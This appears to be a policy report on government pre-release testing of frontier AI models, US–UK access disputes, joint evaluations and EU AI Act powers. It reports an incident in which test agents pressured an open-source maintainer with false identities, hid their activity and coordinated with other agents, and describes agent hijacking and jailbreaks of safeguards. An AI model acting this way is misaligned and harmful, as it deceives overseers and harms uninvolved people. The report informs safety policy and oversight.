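On 24 September, two days after Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations in New York, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The office, led by Sean Cairncross, had also taken part in the talks over the June order and in the request to limit GPT-5.6. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to Bloomberg.

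A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons for withholding the models. The first was that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, which Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. The second was "because they’re American companies". The official added that this had been the government's policy "with every new frontier model".

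The security reason makes some sense, because a model that finds unknown flaws in common software will also find them in American government systems. The fewer people who have the model before those flaws are fixed, the smaller the risk that someone uses it in an attack. But on its launch day Mythos 5.1 went to a set of American organisations and not to AISI. The security reason would justify this only if AISI were more likely than those organisations to leak or misuse the model, and the official did not say that it was.

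The claim that this had always been the policy is harder to check. Anthropic said the US government and AISI had both tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch, but it did not say who went first. OpenAI could have given GPT-6 Astra to American agencies and then to AISI before the launch. Both cases are compatible with a rule that the United States tests first, but also with there having been no rule, at least before September.

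A request has less legal force than an export order but may be nearly as effective. The June order exposed Anthropic to penalties if it shared the models. The September request, as reported, carried no penalty, so either company could have refused. But both had recently depended on officials' goodwill for a launch, and Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying. The request was also harder to challenge, since the customer who sued in June could cite a letter and a statute.

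### The reversal in October

On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. It said AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister (summarised in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Reuters asked the Trump administration, OpenAI and Anthropic about the report and got no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times.

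Narayan had succeeded where Starmer's government failed in June, but he was asking for less. Starmer had wanted a whole country's users exempted from a legal order, while Narayan needed officials to stop discouraging two or three companies from working with one institute they had worked with for years. The administration was also becoming more open to rules on AI developers. Two days before The Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

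Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report of the request and the restoration of access. That fairly measures the public dispute, but AISI was excluded for longer. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 40 days before access was restored, without first sharing it with AISI, which it would normally have done some weeks before launch.

It is unclear how much access the reversal restored. American developers are allowed to share models with AISI before release, but each company chooses whether to do so, and the reports do not say whether US agencies still go first. In January 2026, when a member of Parliament asked which developers had given AISI early access to their latest models, Narayan answered that the British government does not give a running commentary on models being tested. The public therefore depends on leaks and the documents companies publish with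 each new model. The clearest proof that access had resumed would be a developer's own account of what AISI tested before launch, and when.

AISI's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November, seven weeks after the reversal. The next day he read two passages from the letter to a parliamentary committee, and Byrne (2026) reproduces them in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the directors also judged current safety methods to have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

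These warnings are about control of AI, but they also make access to models more pressing. If companies use unreleased models to build new ones, some of the risk arises before any launch, and a government that first sees a model on launch day will miss that risk. One of the four principles Burnham set out that day was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the laboratories. British experts could do this at an American company only if the company let them in and Washington did not object.

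### What a delay costs

AISI can learn nearly as much about a model after launch as before, because it can run the same simulated attacks on the same version and get the same scores. But the timing of the tests affects who can still use the results.

Before launch, a developer can repair a safeguard, restrict the model to fewer customers or postpone the release. After launch, it can still repair the safeguard, but customers already have the model, and anyone who has found the same weakness may have used it. AISI's early work on Anthropic's models began before the final weeks leading up to launch. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that in September 2025 Anthropic said government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, when changes are presumably easier to make.

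Testing second is a smaller problem for AISI than testing late, provided enough time remains before launch. If a developer shares a model 30 days before launch, the longest period of early access that Executive Order 14409 gives the government, and American agencies use the first 20 days, AISI has ten days to test. The developer must make any fixes in those same ten days. If the Americans finish in a week, AISI has 23 days and the delay hardly matters. If they need all 30, AISI has to test after launch, whatever the purpose of the request. AISI had already found time short in 2024, when it tested o1 alongside the Americans.

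One advantage of going second is that AISI could skip the tests the Americans had already done and look for what they had missed. But the Americans would have to share their methods as well as their conclusions, and the secrecy rules for the new cyber benchmark make that difficult. Without such sharing, AISI would spend much of its shorter testing period repeating American work.

Early testing does not guarantee influence over a release either. In the Lords debate in June, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister did not dispute this. Anthropic's position was that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it aims to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to find. AISI could tell Anthropic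 about a weakness but had no power to delay the launch. The peer wanted Parliament to give it that power, but the minister defended the existing approach, in which regulators deal with AI risks in their own sectors.

The harm from missing Mythos 5.1 was also smaller than it would have been for a model on general sale, because at launch only American organisations could use it, not British companies or the public. Since Anthropic was releasing the model in stages, a test in September or October could still have informed its decision about when to offer it to partners abroad.

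Britain did lose early warning. Defenders can learn from a new model's hacking skills what attackers may be able to do within months, when other developers catch up. In June the British government could advise companies on how to prepare because AISI had seen Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before launch. In September the government had no results of its own for Mythos 5.1 and had to rely on what Anthropic and the US government chose to tell it.

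Countries that rely on AISI's reports lose more, because they have no access of their own. A delay for AISI would also hold up advice like Australia's on Mythos Preview, although Washington's request mentioned only British testers.

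## What do governments still test together?

A government that cannot get a new American model before launch can still test other models with its partners. Since the start of 2025, most joint tests have focused on testing methods and everyday risks, such as AI agents that leak private data. The United States took no part in the two largest exercises, but it kept working with Britain on more sensitive subjects, including safeguards against biological misuse. The table lists the main joint tests that governments have made public since then.

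| Date | Partners | Subject | US involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nine members of the network of institutes | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | No |
| April 2025 | AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, as judges of a public contest | Ways to make AI agents misbehave | Yes |
| July 2025 | Nine members of the network | Agents that leak data, commit fraud or carry out cyber-attacks | No |
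| May to September 2025 | AISI and CAISI, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Safeguards against misuse, and the security of an agent | Yes |
| January 2026 | Singapore and South Korea | Agents that leak data during routine work | No |
| March 2026 | AISI and CAISI, with several companies | Hijacking of agents | Yes |
| July 2026 | AISI and CAISI | Hacking skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3 | Yes |

### Two exercises without the Americans

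All ten members of the network except the United States took part in its February and July 2025 exercises. The American institute had helped run the network's first exercise in 2024.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the February exercise, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia published its account on 10 February, four days before Kyle renamed AISI and almost four months before Lutnick renamed the American institute. The United States was therefore missing from the network's tests before either institute was renamed. American officials do not appear to have given a reason for its absence.

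The July exercise tested agents and was the largest the members had run, according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the work on cyber-attacks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in full.

Singapore's team started with about 160 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. Most came from public test sets, but Kenya wrote ten new ones on frauds such as phishing and impersonation. Members translated the tasks into eight languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, which brought the total to about 1,500. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. Some leak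 tasks were merely vague, such as a request to email someone who shared a name with another contact. The agents' software tools were simulated, so mistakes could not hurt anyone.

Two models acted as agents, two others marked their work, and people checked the marks. The agents passed about 40% of the English tasks. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for the larger agent model and 35% for the smaller one, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that used ordinary conversation. The models and topics differed between the exercises, so the size of the drop is uncertain. An agent could also fail without causing harm, by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools.

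The marking models' results differed from the human markers' on 23% and 28% of tasks, and in most languages the models were too lenient. A government that accepts a foreign result should ask whether a person or only a model marked it, because a model working alone might pass an unsafe agent.

For the cyber work, AISI, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on two public sets of hacking tasks. They gave each model ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time. One model did worse when testers made its output more random, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The testers also found virtual machine faults in 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may be too low.

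AISI warned that the finding about tokens may not apply to stronger models. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was still improving near 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in the joint exercise.

Members withheld the names of all the models and said they were mainly interested in testing methods. An official could not use the results to make a decision about a product, but could use them to ask better questions about another government's report. The network published the results to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

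### The network's new name and first guidance

The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States remained a member, and CAISI hosted the meeting.

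The two countries described the purpose of the network differently. Narayan said that its mission was to build the trust that people need before they adopt AI. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST wrote that CAISI aims for practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions. These aims are compatible with good science, but they give other members some reason to check whether a proposed method favours American products.

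In February 2026, the network published a list of practices its members agreed on and questions they had not settled. According to UK AISI, one open question was how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it. The first full guidance followed in July, when members met in Seoul. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, had promised it in April.

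NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives advice, much of it on elicitation, to outside testers who assess models for businesses and governments. Testers should adjust their prompts on one part of a question set, typically 70% to 80% of it, and report scores only from questions they did not look at while adjusting. Otherwise, the prompts may suit those particular questions and make the model look more capable than it is. Testers should also keep complete logs and record the model version, the company that ran it, the number of attempts and whether the model's safeguards were on. A foreign government needs most of these details to judge a result, so it would gain a lot if testers followed the advice and shared their records.

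The guidance has little to do with weapons. NAAIMES lists cyber misuse risk as one possible reason for testing, but leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, expert assessment of specialised skills and studies of how much a model helps a person. Testers need such methods to find out whether someone could use a model to make a weapon or break into a network. NAAIMES also leaves out how to interpret results, so members still have no common threshold for concern.

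Members did discuss sensitive tests in separate papers. Canada's innovation department (ISED) published the Canadian institute's contribution, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which argues for enough detail that readers can understand and trust a result. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says testers should still withhold sensitive material, such as chemical, biological or nuclear test questions and methods for defeating safeguards. France's institute advised testers with little money to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. Members plan to work on agents next.

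### What Britain and the United States test together

The most sensitive joint work since 2024 took place between May and September 2025, just before and after Lutnick renamed the American institute. OpenAI and Anthropic described it on the same day in September.

AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. The two teams met about once a week. Each time AISI found a way past the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them and AISI tried again. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. By the end, it thought an attacker would need sophisticated techniques and would probably trigger enough warnings to get banned.

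CAISI looked for ways to break into ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. It found two new flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

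NIST says CAISI's evaluations were "completed in partnership with" AISI. OpenAI's account suggests that the two institutes mostly divided the work, whereas in 2024 both had measured the same model. At Anthropic, they worked on the same subject. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that both institutes, each under its own agreement, tested the filters meant to block jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before launch. One attack falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed a request. Another exposed a weakness so basic that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards. The company did not say which institute found what.

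AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* presented the work as proof that the British-American partnership was valuable. The work shows that the two governments continued to cooperate closely on a weapons-related risk after both institutes were renamed. But the companies chose what to report, and they described weaknesses found in their safeguards rather than how much the unprotected models could help someone build a weapon. Another government could learn from these accounts how to test safeguards, but not how dangerous the models were.

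Governments have regularly tested the hijacking of AI agents together. The US AI Safety Institute joined AISI as a judge in a public contest on agent failures, according to an April announcement by Gray Swan (2025), the security company involved. In a later contest, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attempt succeeded against each model. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true.

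The resulting paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), has authors from both institutes and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. CAISI helped with the method of analysis and was due to receive data on the attacks for its own tests. Gray Swan ran the contest, so this was more a joint analysis than a test that two governments ran together.

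Staff of the two institutes also work together on how to read test logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) has one author from CAISI, and most of the others work at AISI, universities or other organisations. It describes a model that scored unexpectedly low on 40 hacking challenges. The logs showed that the model had sometimes refused to continue because a step seemed too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many of these refusals, so testers need better ways to find them.

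The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 tested a dangerous capability more directly, but the model is Chinese, so the assessment revealed no American company's secrets.

The partnership has not ended. On 12 October 2026, a day after news that AISI had regained early access to American models, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) identified CAISI, under its latest name, as a partner. But the two institutes have not published a joint measurement of an unreleased American model's capabilities since their December 2024 report on o1.

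### Agreements between smaller powers

Singapore and South Korea have tested AI agents together without Britain or the United States. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AISI, 2026) announced the results in January, and *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) gave a longer account in June. The two countries gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as handling a refund or preparing for a new employee's first day. They tested whether the agents would leak private information while trying to help, with no attacker involved.

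The Korean and Singaporean institutes agreed on the scenarios and the main features of the agents and the marking, but each built its own test system. In both, another model played the user. The Korean agent had to decide when to ask the simulated user a question, while in Singapore's system the agent and the user took turns. By comparing the systems, the teams could see whether a result depended on how one of them had built the test.

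They also separated competence from safety. If an agent is supposed to email a manager without mentioning an employee's illness and never sends the email, it leaks nothing, but it has not shown that it can keep the secret. Baek and colleagues marked such cases "not applicable" and counted them separately. No agent was fully correct and fully safe across all tasks, and agents that finished a task often mishandled data in the process. Other institutes could apply the same rule to dangerous-capability tests, where a model that gets stuck early may also look safer than it is.

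Britain has also looked for partners of similar size. Kendall said in late April 2026 that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. According to Reuters, she said many countries wanted to learn from AISI after it evaluated Mythos Preview, but that this would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. The June export order and the September request cannot have prompted her statement, because both came later. Germany would be a new partner, since it belongs to the network only through the EU. Britain does not appear to have announced a joint test with Germany, or one with France outside the network.

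The clearest result so far is the agreement with Canada of 13 October 2026, which renews a partnership from 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

- **Information:** The two governments will improve their arrangements for sharing information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are the intelligence partners Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.
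- **Technical work:** They will set up regular exchanges on AI capabilities, new risks and test methods. They are also "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities".
- **Standards:** They will work on compatible security standards and choose priorities for future international ones.

None of this appears to be legally binding. The Cabinet Office gives no budget, deadlines or means of enforcement, and does not say which models the two institutes might test. The promise of regular exchanges is fairly firm, but "exploring" does not commit either side to sending staff or running tests. Kendall's plan was only a statement of intent, and the network's members are also free to ignore its guidance.

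The mention of Five Eyes channels may prove the most useful part. Britain could use them to send Canada findings too sensitive to publish, and Canada would already have the cleared staff and secure systems to receive them. Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Kenya and all the EU countries are outside these channels. If Britain moves its most important findings to Five Eyes channels, some members of the network could receive less than they did when AISI published its results.

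### Why the larger groups test safer subjects

Governments' published joint work concentrates on methods and less sensitive risks, especially when many countries take part. One reason is that the whole network can use public test questions and open models without exposing anyone's secrets. A biological test would require members to agree on who could see the questions and answers, and some members may lack secure systems. The network started with school mathematics and reading comprehension in 2024, so its later exercises do not show a retreat from more dangerous subjects, and the cyber tasks of July 2025 were a step towards them.

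AISI and CAISI account for most of the exceptions, but even their published work concerns safeguards, product security or a Chinese model. Governments may also run joint tests in secret, and those would be the most likely to cover weapons. The public record is therefore better evidence of what governments will discuss openly than of everything they test together.

Tests on less sensitive subjects can still be important. A hospital is probably more likely to use an agent that sends a patient's file to the wrong person than to face a biological attack planned with AI. Tests of leaks and hijacking help many governments with decisions they already have to make, but are of little use to a ministry deciding whether a new model calls for emergency defences.

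### When agents under test acted against real people

An incident at AISI in July 2026 made joint tests of hacking skills harder to arrange safely. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system where agents were attempting a simulated cyber-attack. They found that one agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, then disclosed the incident in August.

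AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that the test involved seven models and 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations without their operators' authorisation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, the Mythos 5 agent researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the malicious code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

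AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not broken out of a sealed system. It had also turned off the developers' anti-hacking filters to measure the models' full abilities. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI admitted that it had not reviewed the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It could not say when the agents had identified their targets as real.

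Other tests had avoided this danger. Singapore and South Korea ran most of their tools on local copies with invented data. NAAIMES also advised testers to turn off internet access where it was not essential, mainly to stop models from looking up answers. The Australian Government published that guidance, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), on 24 July, the day before AISI's agents began their unauthorised activity. The guidance did not cover agent tests in detail, however, and a hacking test without internet access may understate what a real attacker could do.

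UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the end of September. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the institute now limits internet access more tightly, monitors tests as they run and has revised how it designs tests and the systems that contain them. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. On 23 October, AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

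The pause overlapped with the weeks when AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1. Even with access, AISI would have had to postpone its riskiest cyber tests for most of September. The White House could have cited the incident as a reason to make Britain wait, but it was not one of the two reasons an official gave Politico that month.

A developer that hands a model to a government now has to consider whether the testers can contain it as well as keep it secret. The most informative tests often need a version with fewer safeguards, which can also do the most damage if something goes wrong. AISI's response gives partners some reassurance because its own staff caught the problem and published an account of their mistakes. But the activity had gone on for about three days before they noticed, and a volunteer's caution stopped the most serious attack.

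Governments that run a shared test will need to agree in advance on internet access, on who watches the agents and can stop them, and on who warns the victims and the public. If Britain and Canada coordinate a hacking test, an agent running in London could target a programmer in Toronto, so Canada would also need enough information about AISI's systems to judge the risk for itself. Real-time monitoring and specialised security staff cost money. If developers make such protections a condition of access, the smaller institutes in the network may find it harder to get models with the safeguards removed.

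## Whose results will other governments accept?

Governments may distrust even a published result if they think the testers wanted a particular answer. CAISI faces this problem with its reports on Chinese models, because Lutnick told it both to assess adversaries' systems and to defend American technology abroad. But CAISI describes its methods in some detail, and anyone can download most of the models it tested, so other governments can check part of the work.

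### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI began with DeepSeek. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others built by CAISI with universities and federal agencies. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark. Its lead was widest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini, also cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

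CAISI then tested security. It tried to hijack AI agents in a simulated workplace. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, followed the hidden instructions 12 times as often as the leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also asked politically sensitive questions and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

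CAISI has since reported on other Chinese models, once together with AISI.

| Date and model | American comparison models | Abilities | Security and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark | Much easier to hijack and jailbreak; more party narratives |
| December 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | 40% on a hacking benchmark, against 73.5% for GPT-5 | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
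| May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind | No results |
| July 2026, GLM-5.2 | Several OpenAI and Anthropic models | Similar to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier | No successful hijacking with public attacks |
| July 2026, Kimi K3 (with AISI) | Leading models, unnamed | Reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 | Did not refuse hacking tasks |

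The later reports include results that favour the Chinese models. CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on one set of mathematics problems, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. GLM-5.2 also held out longer against attacks tailored to it than other downloadable models did, though not as long as the closed American ones. An institute that only wanted to discredit Chinese products could have left these results out.

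To estimate how far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro was, CAISI (2026) adapted a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI got the eight-month figure by comparing V4 Pro's score with those of earlier American models. The estimate depends on which benchmarks CAISI chose and on its decision to weight five subject areas equally.

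### What another government can check

Other governments could repeat much of this work. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented servers and published many of its settings. It also reproduced some of the developers' scores to check that it had set the models up correctly. Another institute with enough computing power could download the same models and run the public benchmarks. The US institute used AgentDojo, an open framework from ETH Zurich, for early hijacking tests on an American model, according to NIST. But its GLM-5.2 hijacking results come from a private benchmark, so other governments would have to build their own benchmark.

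The private benchmarks matter because DeepSeek V4 Pro did relatively badly on them. It scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 91% for Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6. Developers cannot train on a private test, but a foreign official might suspect that CAISI had designed one that suited American models.

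Other results make that suspicion less plausible. V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 percentage points on a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation made and keeps partly private. CAISI says it chose its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek itself put the model three to six months behind the best. AISI separately estimated a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills. These estimates measure different things, but a Chinese company, a British institute and an American one all found a gap of months rather than years.

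CAISI describes DeepSeek's position less fairly. It says the company's data put V4 Pro level with models released about two months earlier. That may be a reasonable reading of the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but the company had publicly admitted to a larger gap. An official who read only the American report could think DeepSeek had claimed more than it did.

Accepting the results does not commit a government to a particular response. Lutnick said the DeepSeek report showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but for Kenya's government, GPT-5 is also foreign AI. AISI drew a different lesson from its own study of downloadable models. It warned that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). A government can accept the measurements and follow AISI's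 advice without sharing Lutnick's aim of American dominance.

The test of political narratives depends most on the tester's point of view, because someone has to decide which statements are misleading. CAISI checked only for one government's views. The results by language are still useful abroad. Kimi K2 Thinking repeated few Chinese Communist Party talking points in Spanish or Arabic, so a Spanish-speaking ministry has less reason to worry than the Chinese-language score suggests. CAISI's reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 don't include this test.

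### Criticism of the DeepSeek report

Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with few restrictions, called the 2025 report a political "hit piece". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he argues that CAISI blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's servers in China and running a downloaded model at home, which sends no data to the company. He also points out that the report contains no evidence of backdoors (hidden ways to control a model), although CAISI's duties include looking for them. He objects to the private benchmarks and to the lack of any test for American bias.

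Some of Hartford's criticism is wrong. He says CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but the comparison included OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss. He also says CAISI claimed a higher price per token, when it actually compared the cost of reaching similar performance. He has an interest in the dispute, since he objects to many of the safeguards CAISI measured. But he is right that CAISI tested only for Chinese bias, and his distinction between DeepSeek's online service and its downloadable models matters to any ministry that wants to use DeepSeek.

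CAISI does not appear to have answered him directly. Some of its later reports address similar concerns, though he may not have prompted the changes. In the V4 Pro report, CAISI identifies the non-public benchmarks and says it did not pick benchmarks to fit the results. In the GLM-5.2 report, it says it used no Chinese online service and warns that tests of such services might give different results.

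### Have other governments used the reports?

Britain has gone furthest. UK AISI carried out the Kimi K3 assessment with CAISI and lists it among its own publications, so two governments endorse the same results. NIST says the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times.

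The American models averaged 76.2% on the exploit benchmark, more than twice Kimi K3's score, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). An outside tester could check Kimi K3's score by running the model, but could not do the same for the American average because the institutes did not name the models behind it.

No other government appears to have publicly based a decision on one of CAISI's reports. Several had already acted against DeepSeek. Italy's data protection authority took action against its app in January 2025, and Australia banned its products from government devices the following month, long before CAISI published anything. Both were worried mainly about data and security. A foreign restriction on a Chinese model is therefore poor evidence that the government imposing it accepted CAISI's findings.

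American politicians are now asking allies to go further. A report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) compares Chinese AI models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American networks bought cheaply and later had to remove at great expense. It recommends working with allies and warns that ordinary evaluations may miss some differences in how Chinese models behave. If the evidence for that warning is in the report's classified annex, a foreign ministry cannot check it the way it could check a benchmark score.

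### When security agencies make a result more convincing

Involving security agencies can also make a result more credible. A civilian tester can count how many hacking tasks a model solves, but may not know whether those tasks resemble real attacks. Signals intelligence agencies encounter real attacks in their work. Even Budd (2026), who wants CAISI to publish more, calls the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class".

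NSA specialists advised the civilian testers in the 2024 test of o1, so the test combined intelligence and civilian expertise. Australia's later advice on Mythos Preview showed that a signals intelligence agency could trust AISI's published work. Agencies that share intelligence already know a good deal about each other's methods and past mistakes.

If the NSA says a simulated attack is realistic, an allied defence ministry has good reason to take that seriously. But the NSA has no special authority on whether a Chinese model offers good value or which political answers are misleading. Governments outside the alliance may also suspect it of withholding weaknesses it wants to exploit. They would find the results most convincing if the agency helped write the tasks and an independent institute could rerun enough of them to check the scores.

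### Why the EU must reach its own findings

EU officials can make only limited use of an American result, even if they fully trust it. The EU's AI Act sets rules for developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk". Under the Act's timetable, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026.

Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when a developer's documents are not enough to show compliance, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the model's online interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AISI has no comparable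 power.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an Article 92 evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". A CAISI or AISI report can give the AI Office a reason to investigate, and the Act's scientific panel of independent experts could use one when it alerts the office to a danger. But neither report is an Article 92 evaluation, so the office needs its own findings to use this power, even if it runs the same benchmarks and gets the same score.

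The confidentiality rules in Article 78 protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that protect it well enough. The EU could therefore receive unpublished test results from abroad. The article sets out how officials must protect such material, but does not exempt them from explaining a decision to the company concerned.

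Article 2 of the EU AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security intact and excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or security purposes. A French or German intelligence service could therefore use a secret American report to keep a model off its own computers without involving the AI Office. But a commercial model is not exempt just because armies also use it. Member states may also withhold information from the Commission if they think disclosing it would harm their essential security interests, so France could receive an American warning and not pass it to the AI Office.

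### Secret evidence and the duty to give reasons

Suppose the NSA tells the AI Office in confidence that a model can break into well-defended networks, and the office wants the developer to withdraw it. The Act gives developers the same procedural rights that companies have under EU rules on product checks. The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it decides, and it must state the exact grounds for its decision. The developer can then challenge the decision in the EU courts.

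A developer cannot respond properly if it is told only that an ally has reported its model to be dangerous. It might want to show that the testers used an old version or switched off safeguards that ordinary customers cannot remove, but the office would need American permission to reveal those details. The company may already know them, because Executive Order 14409 allows US agencies to share their assessments with developers. Even then, it might not be free to discuss them in a European court.

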